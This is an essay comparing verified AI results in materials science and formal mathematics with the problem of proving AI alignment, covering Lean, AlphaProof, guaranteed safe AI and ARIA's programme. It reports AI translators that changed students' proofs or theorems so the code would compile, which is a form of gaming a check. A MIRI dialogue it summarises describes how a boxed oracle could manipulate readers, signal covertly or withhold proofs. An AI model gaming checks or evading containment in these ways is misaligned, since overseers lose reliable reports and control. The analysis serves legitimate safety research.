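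The predictions had some independent support. Other researchers had already made 736 of the stable crystals, and 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements still looked stable under a more accurate form of DFT. The experimental matches are the better evidence, since a more accurate calculation at absolute zero provides little information about disorder at high temperature.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. They picked ten entries at random from GNoME's list of stable structures and found that each had a known structural counterpart, usually with higher symmetry. Treating disordered atoms as ordered lowers a crystal's symmetry, so they also compared symmetry across the whole list. The four most common symmetry types accounted for about 34% of GNoME's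 crystals, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among measured crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1%. The ten entries are therefore unlikely to have been an unlucky draw. Usefulness is also doubtful for more than 18,000 of the compounds, because they contain radioactive elements, such as actinium, that are available only in minute quantities.

Later estimates suggest that disorder affects most of the list. The computational chemist Johannes Margraf and colleagues trained a model on measured crystals to predict which compounds would be disordered. The model predicted disorder in 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds, according to a 2025 news feature in Nature. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) examined 45,195 GNoME compounds that contain four elements, at least three of them metals, and that its own model predicted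 could be made. In 39,067 of them, at least two of the metals have atoms of similar size, which makes mixing possible but not certain.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of GNoME's lead researchers, accepted in the same feature that many of the ordered structures would probably prove disordered. He described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating. A DeepMind spokesperson added that it had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds. These are reasonable defences of GNoME as a research tool, but much more modest than the claim of a tenfold expansion in known stable materials.

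### The A-Lab dispute

Alongside the GNoME paper, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and DeepMind published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy et al., 2023), which describes an attempt to automate the laboratory work too. In their A-Lab, machine-learning models propose recipes, robots mix and heat the powders, and other models identify the products from X-ray diffraction, the pattern that X-rays make when they scatter off a powder. In the paper's original version, Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" out of 58 targets in 17 days.

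In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed these compounds and two more that the A-Lab's makers had obtained with human help, and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds the A-Lab had tried to make. They also found the automated analysis of the diffraction patterns unreliable. Different structures can produce the same pattern, so a good match with the target does not show that the target is present. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also test whether known compounds would explain the data.

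Robert Palgrave, one of Leeman's co-authors, first criticised the experimental analysis on the social network X soon after the A-Lab paper came out. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 that a person could certainly do a better analysis, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve (Chemistry World, 2024). Ceder later told Nature that researchers normally count a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound as a success.

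Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Author Correction* that by "novel" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After a manual reanalysis checked by outside reviewers, they confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and classed four as inconclusive. The paper now reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and acknowledges that, for many of them, the same or closely related compositions had been reported earlier.

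In the correction, the A-Lab's makers withdraw the claim that the materials were new to science but maintain that most of the identifications were right. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions, because they count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues may count the same powder as a known compound. The work holds up fairly well as a demonstration that robots can make compounds from a list, but it is poor evidence that an automated system can tell when it has discovered something.

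### Which case alignment resembles

Alignment looks much more like materials discovery than like protein structure prediction. An archive comparable to the Protein Data Bank would need to cover many AI systems and include, for each one, a confirmed answer to whether it is aligned. Researchers can record how systems behave in tests, but they have no equivalent of X-ray crystallography for determining whether a system is aligned.

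Behavioural tests are more like DFT. They are informative and quick enough to repeat, but researchers run them under conditions that differ from the ones that matter most. A system that behaves well in a low-stakes test may not behave well when it has real power, much as a crystal that is stable at absolute zero may not form in a furnace.

The A-Lab also shows how several automated steps can share a mistake. The calculations that picked its targets assumed ordered crystals, and the software that identified its products looked for patterns simulated from those structures. Agreement between the two was therefore weak evidence that the products were ordered. The same problem could arise if one AI system proposed alignment methods and the system judging them tended to miss the same flaws.

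Alignment researchers lack the stock of measured answers that materials scientists can check predictions against. Chemists outside the A-Lab could compare its diffraction patterns with a large database of measured crystals and find the errors, and nobody was hurt in the meantime. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) proposes using models trained on measured crystals to flag suspect predictions before anyone relies on them. To use a similar method, alignment researchers would first have to create the ground truth to train on.

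The PDB also started out nearly empty, and alignment researchers could build an archive of their own, beginning with small systems whose flaws they had planted and therefore knew. This is a sensible project, but the answers would have to carry over to much more capable systems. AlphaFold's accuracy fell when it had few related sequences to draw on, even though its test proteins came from the same evolutionary process as its training proteins. An AI system more capable than any in the archive might not closely resemble any of them.

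## How theorem provers learn from a proof checker

A computer can check whether a new proof is correct without an archive of measured answers. For a learning system, this makes mathematics more like Go than like protein folding, because the system can attempt problems that nobody has solved and still get an exact result for each attempt.

The proof has to be formal, which means it uses a language precise enough for every step to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. Many AI systems use one called Lean, together with Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have built.

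### What Lean checks

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give an example that fits on two lines once the theorem has a name:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states the theorem that, for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true, then "Q and P" is true. Lean treats a proof of "P and Q" as an ordered pair, a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. The second line proves the theorem with a function that takes such a pair, names its parts `hp` and `hq`, and returns them in the opposite order.

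A small program called the kernel then checks that the function returns the proof stated in the first line. Since `hq` is a proof of Q and `hp` is a proof of P, the new pair is a proof of "Q and P", and the kernel accepts it. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the function would return a proof of "P and Q", and Lean would reject it.

People usually write longer proofs with tactics, commands that build the proof a step at a time. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. The kernel checks the finished proof, whether it was written by a student, a stranger or an AI system, so even a complicated or faulty tactic doesn't put the result at risk. Readers have to trust the kernel and a few standard axioms, and check that the proof doesn't contain `sorry`, the keyword that Lean's users put in place of a missing step.

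A prover can be unreliable and still useful because the checker rejects every false proof. A formal proof also covers the worst case, which KataGo's self-play did not. A theorem about all whole numbers holds even for those nobody would have thought to test.

### How AlphaProof learned

DeepMind adapted AlphaProof from AlphaZero. The board position becomes the list of statements still to be proved, and a move becomes a tactic. A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the tree search by suggesting tactics and estimating how many more steps the proof needs. The system loses one point for each tactic, so it learns to prefer short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proving, AlphaProof scores the position by the part with the longest proof and concentrates its search on the part that looks hardest.

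AlphaProof trained first on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib. It could then write valid Lean and imitate human proofs, but to get much better, it needed problems to practise on. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but a prover needs a different statement for each attempt, and people had written far too few in Lean.

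Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to serve as the first training examples. For some problems with a known good translation, the model produced new ones, and AlphaProof tried to prove that the new and old versions were equivalent. The translations it proved equivalent became further training examples, about 70,000 in the end. The finished translator turned roughly 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements by producing multiple versions of each problem.

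Many of these translations were wrong, but this did little harm in training. A mistranslated problem is still a definite mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove, and Lean checks the result in the same way.

In the main stage of training, AlphaProof received one statement at a time, with a random instruction to prove or disprove it. The steps of successful proofs became training data, and AlphaProof discarded failed attempts. The software that assigned the problems prioritised new ones and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed more computing time after each failure. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one day of computing on one of Google's specialised chips). The translation had taken even more, about 100,000 TPU-days.

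For the hardest problems, AlphaProof does extra training on the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, including simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. A copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original problem until it proves the original or runs out of time. Hubert and colleagues measured how much this helped on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, and the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

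| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The IMO set leaves out geometry because Mathlib lacked many of the definitions needed to state the problems. Even with the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved only about 20% of the combinatorics problems, compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

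### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Human experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Their attempts to translate one of them, a combinatorics problem, failed throughout the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly translated three of the five.

Lean also needs a definite statement to prove, and four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer first. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones with ten minutes of search per candidate. For the three of these problems that it went on to solve, AlphaProof disproved 99%, 98% and only 7% of the wrong answers.

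AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, far longer than the contestants had. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians marked the solutions under the official rules and gave each full marks. The total was 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

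Newer provers have gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all twelve problems of the 2025 Putnam competition. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of problems in Lean, reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a combination of AlphaProof and Gemini, settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. General language models with access to Lean now do better than AlphaProof alone on some tests.

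AlphaProof's success is good evidence that a narrow system can learn a great deal from a reliable verifier. But only the prover was narrow. A general language model translated the practice problems, guessed the answers and wrote the problem variants, and people translated the Olympiad problems used to test the system.

### AlphaEvolve and scores written by people

Many problems have no ready-made checker, but people can write a program that scores the answers. AlphaEvolve relies on such a program, which the user usually supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's candidate solutions are also programs. A language model produces them by changing the better ones found so far.

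For the hexagon problem that Wei mentions, the score can be the size of the outer hexagon, provided the eleven inner ones fit without overlapping. In 2025 DeepMind reported a packing with an outer side of about 3.931 units, down from the previous best known of 3.943. Anyone can confirm this result by checking the coordinates, without knowing how AlphaEvolve found it.

The score is also graded, so AlphaEvolve can build on a packing that is slightly better than the last one. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, which is why AlphaProof had to learn its own estimate of how close it was to finishing. AlphaEvolve's disadvantage is that people have to write a new evaluator for each kind of problem, and any mistake in it becomes part of the objective. If an evaluator allows the hexagons to overlap very slightly, to make room for rounding errors, the search will tend to use up the whole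 allowance because overlapping packings score better.

A good evaluator can take longer to write than the programming alone would require. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, found that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only after seeing the first results.

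*LeanSide* (2026) describes software that satisfied an automatic check at the expense of its instructions. The software translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean, and it was instructed to keep each student's meaning, even when the student was wrong. But some mistakes, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, produce malformed Lean code that won't compile. The software kept revising its translation until the code compiled, and in 12 cases it corrected the student's mistake in the process. Expert reviewers found unfaithful translations of 22 out of 117 incorrect steps, where a teacher would most need a faithful translation, compared with 18 out of 1,038 correct ones.

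### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it does not check whether that statement matches the intended one. *Formal Conjectures* documents many cases where it didn't. In one, the Lean code was supposed to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it required an odd coefficient for every power of *x*, including powers above the polynomial's degree. In *x* + 1, for example, the coefficients of *x*² and all higher powers are zero, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so a prover could have "proved" any claim about all polynomials with odd coefficients, because no counterexample could exist.

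Another error was a misplaced bracket in the Lean statement of an Erdős problem. The problem asks whether a certain ratio has an infinite upper limit, which here means that it takes arbitrarily large values. The bracket put "equals infinity" inside the expression whose limit Lean was to take, which made the question meaningless.

By the time of the paper, contributors had fixed 291 faulty statements, some written by people and some with the help of AI. In about 87% of them, the original mathematics was clear and the mistake was in the translation. In most of the others, the source left out something that experts would take for granted, or people had introduced an error while repeating the problem. Some problems are unclear from the start. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the published wording of that problem was vague, and that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended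 when Kevin Barreto announced in January 2026 that an AI system called Aristotle had proved it.

Trying to prove and disprove the statements helps catch these mistakes. AlphaProof regularly tries both across the Formal Conjectures collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements. A suspiciously easy proof or an unexpected disproof is a good warning. But some faulty statements are about as hard to prove as correct ones, and *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that a successful proof doesn't show whether the statement is faithful. Human review also misses some mistakes. An audit of 100 statements from the collection found 14 unfaithful ones. Seven were still valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

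### How often automatic translation fails

Before the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof's translator got 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on the first attempt, and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. It got only a third of the IMO combinatorics problems right. *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning in some way.

The most detailed measurements come from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models both rated it faithful. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which could run Lean and revise its work, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the full test. Human reviewers then examined all 67 translations that had compiled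 but failed, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors, nearly a quarter of all the statements.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what each of the agent's tools contributed. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the improvement in how often the code compiled, but nearly half of that improvement came from translations that failed the test of meaning. Compiling is a proxy for a good translation, and the agent often got its code to compile by changing the theorem.

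Newer models make far fewer translation errors. GPT-5.2, used as the judge, accepted single attempts by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5 for 83% of the statements each, compared with 21% for its own single attempts. A closer review attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly assessing its own work, and textbook statements are easier to state precisely than most research questions. Even so, the improvement is large enough that the older error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do with ordinary mathematics.

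Another risk in translating a whole argument is that the system may prove the right theorem by a different route. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model wrote a correct proof using the right factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

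Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One lemma (an intermediate result) in the written paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore a weaker claim. They argue only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. The main theorem is less open to this concern. OpenAI took its formal statement from the Formal Conjectures collection, with only technical changes, so the statement did not depend on the system trying to prove it.

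That is a sensible arrangement for proving anything about alignment, but it requires people to write the right statement first. Mathematicians can test a definition of a polynomial against examples they all agree on. They would have far fewer such examples for a definition of deception, and a mistake could be just as easy to miss. If the definition were so strict that no action counted as deceptive, Lean would accept a valid proof that an AI system never deceives anyone.

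## Whether alignment can be stated as a theorem

A theorem prover can help with alignment only if someone gives it the right theorem to prove. Two invented characters, Alice and Bob, discuss this difficulty in a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of powerful AI.

Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because she thinks it would be safer than one that acts in the world. Bob keeps finding ways such a system could do harm if its goals turned out wrong, such as manipulating the person who reads its answers or sending a signal through the time it takes to reply. In response, Alice keeps restricting what the AI can do. In her final design, the provability oracle, people choose a theorem in advance and state it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The sealed AI looks for a proof and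 passes it to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed with thermite.

Bob agrees that it might work. The AI can't choose the theorem or get a false one accepted, but it could withhold a proof it had found. A hostile system could influence people this way if their next step depended on the answer. People could reduce this risk by deciding in advance what to ask and how long to wait for an answer.

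Bob objects that the oracle is now useless for preventing a catastrophe. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, but MIRI's research doesn't depend on the answer. Bob estimates that such an oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's own field perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems. When Alice proposes that the AI suggest theorems too, Bob worries that it could slip something dangerous into the design of future AI systems.

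### A plan that Yudkowsky would switch to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was willing to support research on a theorem-proving AI if anyone could find a suitable theorem for it to prove. In a September 2021 debate on the difficulty of alignment, Richard Ngo asked him whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered in terms of a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop other developers from destroying the world with the same technology. He said that if an AI that only proved theorems could perform one, this would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research.

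Yudkowsky imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People could then try to train a fairly shallow system through self-play, relying on a vast memory for proof patterns and a very deep search. He thought this approach was plausible but not certain to work. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes another passage in which he said "I would pivot there!" about a plan that needed only a proof.

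But he denied that "help us solve alignment" has much in common with proving the ABC conjecture. He expected alignment work to require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail. Since 2021, AI systems have settled open mathematical problems, so the prover in his example looks much less speculative. Nobody has found the theorem. (Whether so strong a prover would stay narrow is a separate question.)

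*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a plan that doesn't require an alignment theorem. The plan is to earn a fortune by using a mathematical AI to solve formally stated problems in fields such as finance and materials science, then fund an international organisation to monitor dangerous AI research and campaign to ban it. One reader replied that this was two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with it. That seems right, and the proofs would contribute little to the second plan, which is political.

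### Soares and the function that picks actions

After MIRI published this debate and others from late 2021, a questioner asked why a prover couldn't work on part of alignment. The part in question was inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective it was trained on. The questioner sketched a theorem of this form:

∃ *f* : (*A* → ℝ) → *A* such that *P*(*f*)

Here *A* is the set of possible actions. The optimiser *f* takes a function that scores every action, and *f* returns one action. *P* is a safety property, such as never creating another optimiser that defeats the original objective. A suitable proof would also provide the optimiser.

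Nate Soares of MIRI, who had moderated the debate, replied with a slightly different function. In his version, *f* receives a description *w* of how actions lead to outcomes, and returns an action. Suppose that *U* assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. A natural alignment theorem would require *f* to choose the best action:

*U*(*w*(*f*(*w*))) ≥ *U*(*w*(*a*)) for every action *a*

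The argmax function, which scores every action and returns the one with the highest score, already has this property. For a finite list of actions, the proof is one line long.

A hypothetical system that controls the heating in an office illustrates why this achieves so little. Its description of the world covers three actions, and *U* rewards warmth and low cost.

| Action | Outcome in the description | *U* | What would really happen |
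|---|---|---|---|
| Run the boiler as usual | Warm by 8 a.m. | 0.7 | The same |
| Run the boiler all night | Warm by 6 a.m. | 0.8 | The same |
| Seal the air vents and run the boiler | Warm by 6 a.m. at half the cost | 0.9 | Carbon monoxide builds up |

Argmax selects sealing the vents because that option has the highest score, 0.9, so the theorem holds and its proof is correct. But the description left out carbon monoxide, and adding it to the outcomes wouldn't help if *U* still counted only warmth and cost.

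Soares also considered a weaker theorem, in which *f* must find an action worth at least 0.5 using a limited amount of computation. That limit rules out trying every action in a huge space, so the theorem could be hard for a prover. But the guarantee depends on a correct description, and sealing the vents would still meet the 0.5 threshold.

Soares argued that most of the difficulty lies in producing the description. Nobody has the exact laws of physics, and a usable description would have to be much coarser than physics. Even with a good description, it would be hard to work out the consequences of an action, and someone would then have to judge how good those consequences were. In his view, people who could do all this would have solved alignment and a good part of the problem of making AI capable. He allowed that there might be a much simpler theorem whose proof would save everyone, but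 he had never heard of a candidate.

Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. The AI would have to invent the technology to do this. A biologist could perhaps define when two cells match, with a lot of work. Defining "without destroying the world" is far harder, because the definition has to exclude every disaster that new technology might cause, including those nobody has imagined. Yudkowsky said that anyone who could state the whole requirement as a theorem would have done "250% of the work" of aligning an AI.

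The questioner answered that the theorem was only meant to provide a way to build an AI that definitely made the strawberries, even though the AI would almost certainly destroy the world. This would still be progress, because developers can't reliably build a system that pursues even a simple goal of their choosing. I think Soares's objection doesn't refute this reply, because a theorem about a training method could cover every possible *U* and so wouldn't need to define strawberries or human values. But it would need to define what it means for a trained system to pursue an objective, and the questioner admitted to not really understanding what optimisation is.

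### Whether stating the theorem is most of the work

Stating a theorem can be a tiny part of the work. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. So the claim that whoever could state the alignment theorem would already have solved most of alignment needs a reason specific to alignment. Soares's reason is that the definitions in such a theorem would contain most of what people don't know about alignment.

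This argument is convincing for a theorem that a powerful AI system will act well in the world at large. But Soares goes a little too far in saying that people who could write the theorem could probably describe how to build the system directly. Argmax with a perfect description defines the best action, but no computer could run it on a realistic problem. A narrow prover might find a method that a computer could run. Soares reasonably counts that as a capabilities problem, but it would still be valuable for a prover to solve it.

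His argument is much weaker for theorems that require less. A theorem could require only that the Earth stay within conditions people can survive. This avoids most questions about values, but it still needs a description of the world, and it would permit an AI that kept everyone alive in captivity. Modest definitions also tend to have trivial solutions. For example, a computer that is switched off satisfies many safety theorems. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* starts from the idea of building a person's preferences into a smarter machine, and immediately finds a spurious solution to the problem as stated.

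A useful theorem has to be weak enough for people to state but strong enough to matter. Several research programmes are looking for such theorems.

### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Computer chips would check the proof and would not run code without one. Dangerous equipment, such as a DNA synthesiser, would likewise not operate without a proof of safety. An AI could write the code and the proof but not the proof checker, so even a hostile AI could do useful work.

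Each theorem states that a particular program meets a particular specification. People would remain responsible for the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with simpler ones. They write that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. This specification is useful, but simple specifications can leave out a lot. This one would let in a thief who tricked an employee into revealing a password, because the thief would have valid credentials.

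Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the finished code to be a neural network, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then convert what the network had learned into ordinary code. They acknowledge that a network may not be able to explain itself like this until it reaches human-level intelligence, which some researchers think would be too late. As an alternative, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest having another AI study the network from outside.

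One objection is that such proofs are impossible in principle. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. One contributor to *Design, implement and verify* concludes that nobody can decide whether an AI is friendly. Another replies that the same argument would apply to programs that add two numbers. For example, a program could return *a* + *b* unless some other machine stops within *a* steps, in which case it returns *a* + *b* − 1. It adds correctly only if the other machine runs forever, which may be impossible to determine. Yet programmers can easily write a different adding program and prove it correct. Engineers can still design an AI system with a proof in mind, but Rice's theorem is a reason not to expect a proof for whatever network training produces.

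Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. This reasoning concerns whether a proof exists, so engineers who fail to find one don't know whether the system is unsafe or the proof is just hard to find.

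A proof also covers only what its formal model includes. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of important security properties for a family of processor architectures that restrict which parts of memory a program can reach. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports a proof that one processor design performs the memory operations its specification requires, for any stream of instructions. These are strong results about designs, but Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip, and a rare instruction charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the intended design would not detect this. lowRISC advises against relying on any single verification technique. Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and error limits for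 models of physical devices among the unsolved problems.

They were right to expect AI to make proofs about software much easier to produce. In November 2026, DeepMind announced that AI agents had verified core parts of the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to verify the compiled program, instruction by instruction. The project took four weeks, and one of its researchers said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

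People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and human experts reviewed every one, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). The team tested the system by putting two old bugs back into a separate version of the code, and both times it proved the faulty version insecure. This is good evidence that AI can do the proving once people agree on what to prove. Cryptographers had spent decades defining secure messaging, but alignment researchers have no comparable definitions.

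### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others addressed the missing description of the world in a 2024 position paper. ARIA (2024), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, explains that they named a family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI". The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

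The specification can allow for uncertainty. It might limit how much harm the system adds compared with doing nothing:

*P*(harm | the system acts) − *P*(harm | the system does nothing) ≤ *ε*

Both probabilities come from the world model, and people choose the acceptable risk *ε*.

One way to prove that a system never enters a dangerous state is to find a barrier function. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank from reaching 10 metres, where it would overflow. Let *x* be the water level and *B*(*x*) = *x* − 8. The verifier has to confirm three things:

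- *B* is zero or less at every permitted starting level;
- *B* is above zero at every level where the tank overflows;
- if *B* is zero or less now, it will still be zero or less after the controller's next action.

The water then stays at or below 8 metres forever, and the verifier doesn't need to simulate every possible future. An AI can search for a suitable *B* in systems too complicated for people to analyse by hand. But if the world model doesn't include blocked drains, a blocked drain can make the tank overflow even though the proof is valid.

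This approach attempts the work that Soares considered hardest. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) expected that people would eventually be able to build models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions for human flourishing. He accepted that formally verifying a fully general AI may be impossible, and hoped to certify solutions to particular ambitious tasks instead. A certified plan for a power grid could be safe to use even if the AI that produced it was not aligned. That would be very valuable, but it depends on people using the AI only for tasks they can model.

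### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to test these ideas. ARIA reported in November 2024 that Dalrymple hoped to give AI systems the kind of assurance that people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether other AI systems were safe to use in critical areas. When Bengio joined in August 2024, t3n's *Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren* noted that gatekeepers were still hypothetical and that formal verification worked only on fairly small systems.

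Nine teams began applying the approach to particular industries. One Oxford team wanted to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across the British power grid. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) explains that grid operators had not adopted the relevant AI method because it offered no safety guarantees, so the team set out to write rigorous specifications. Another team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Those models cover part of one industry, and a model of everything a general AI system might affect would be vastly larger.

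The programme then changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the required abilities anyway. The programme also dropped a planned round of funding for systems that control physical equipment and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

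ARIA is now funding teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, under clearly stated assumptions about what an attacker can do. A separate team will attack each verified system. An earlier American programme offers a good precedent, since its verified software on a crewed helicopter held up under sustained attacks. ARIA hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and other physical systems later, and its programme is due to end in 2027.

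Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, expects trust to rest increasingly on specifications and their assumptions as AI takes over the proving. Safeguarded AI therefore funds tools for writing and checking specifications, and research on whose preferences they should reflect. Ammann also writes that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The programme may well make the world harder to attack, but for now it does not aim to prove that an AI system is aligned.

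### Formal explanations of neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in the United States, studies the networks themselves. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. ARC wants mathematical explanations precise enough to predict what a network will do in situations where nobody has tested it.

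The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines success for its explanations by comparing them with random sampling. Researchers can estimate a network's average output over some range of inputs by running it on *n* random inputs and averaging the results. The expected squared error is *σ*²/*n*, where *σ*² is the variance of the outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes a "matching sampling principle". Roughly, analysing a network's structure should give estimates at least as good as any that researchers can get by sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents this conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

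Sampling is least useful for rare events, which is where alignment researchers most need help. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Using those tests to estimate the failure rate gives an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. Guessing zero without looking at the network would give a squared error of 10⁻¹⁸, a thousand times smaller. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* makes a similar point about guessing the combination of a lock. Matching the accuracy of sampling would therefore not be enough to show that a method can detect rare disasters.

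The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reached its goal for one simple class of networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating the average output of an untrained multilayer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling. ARC compares this result to the first step of a proof by induction.

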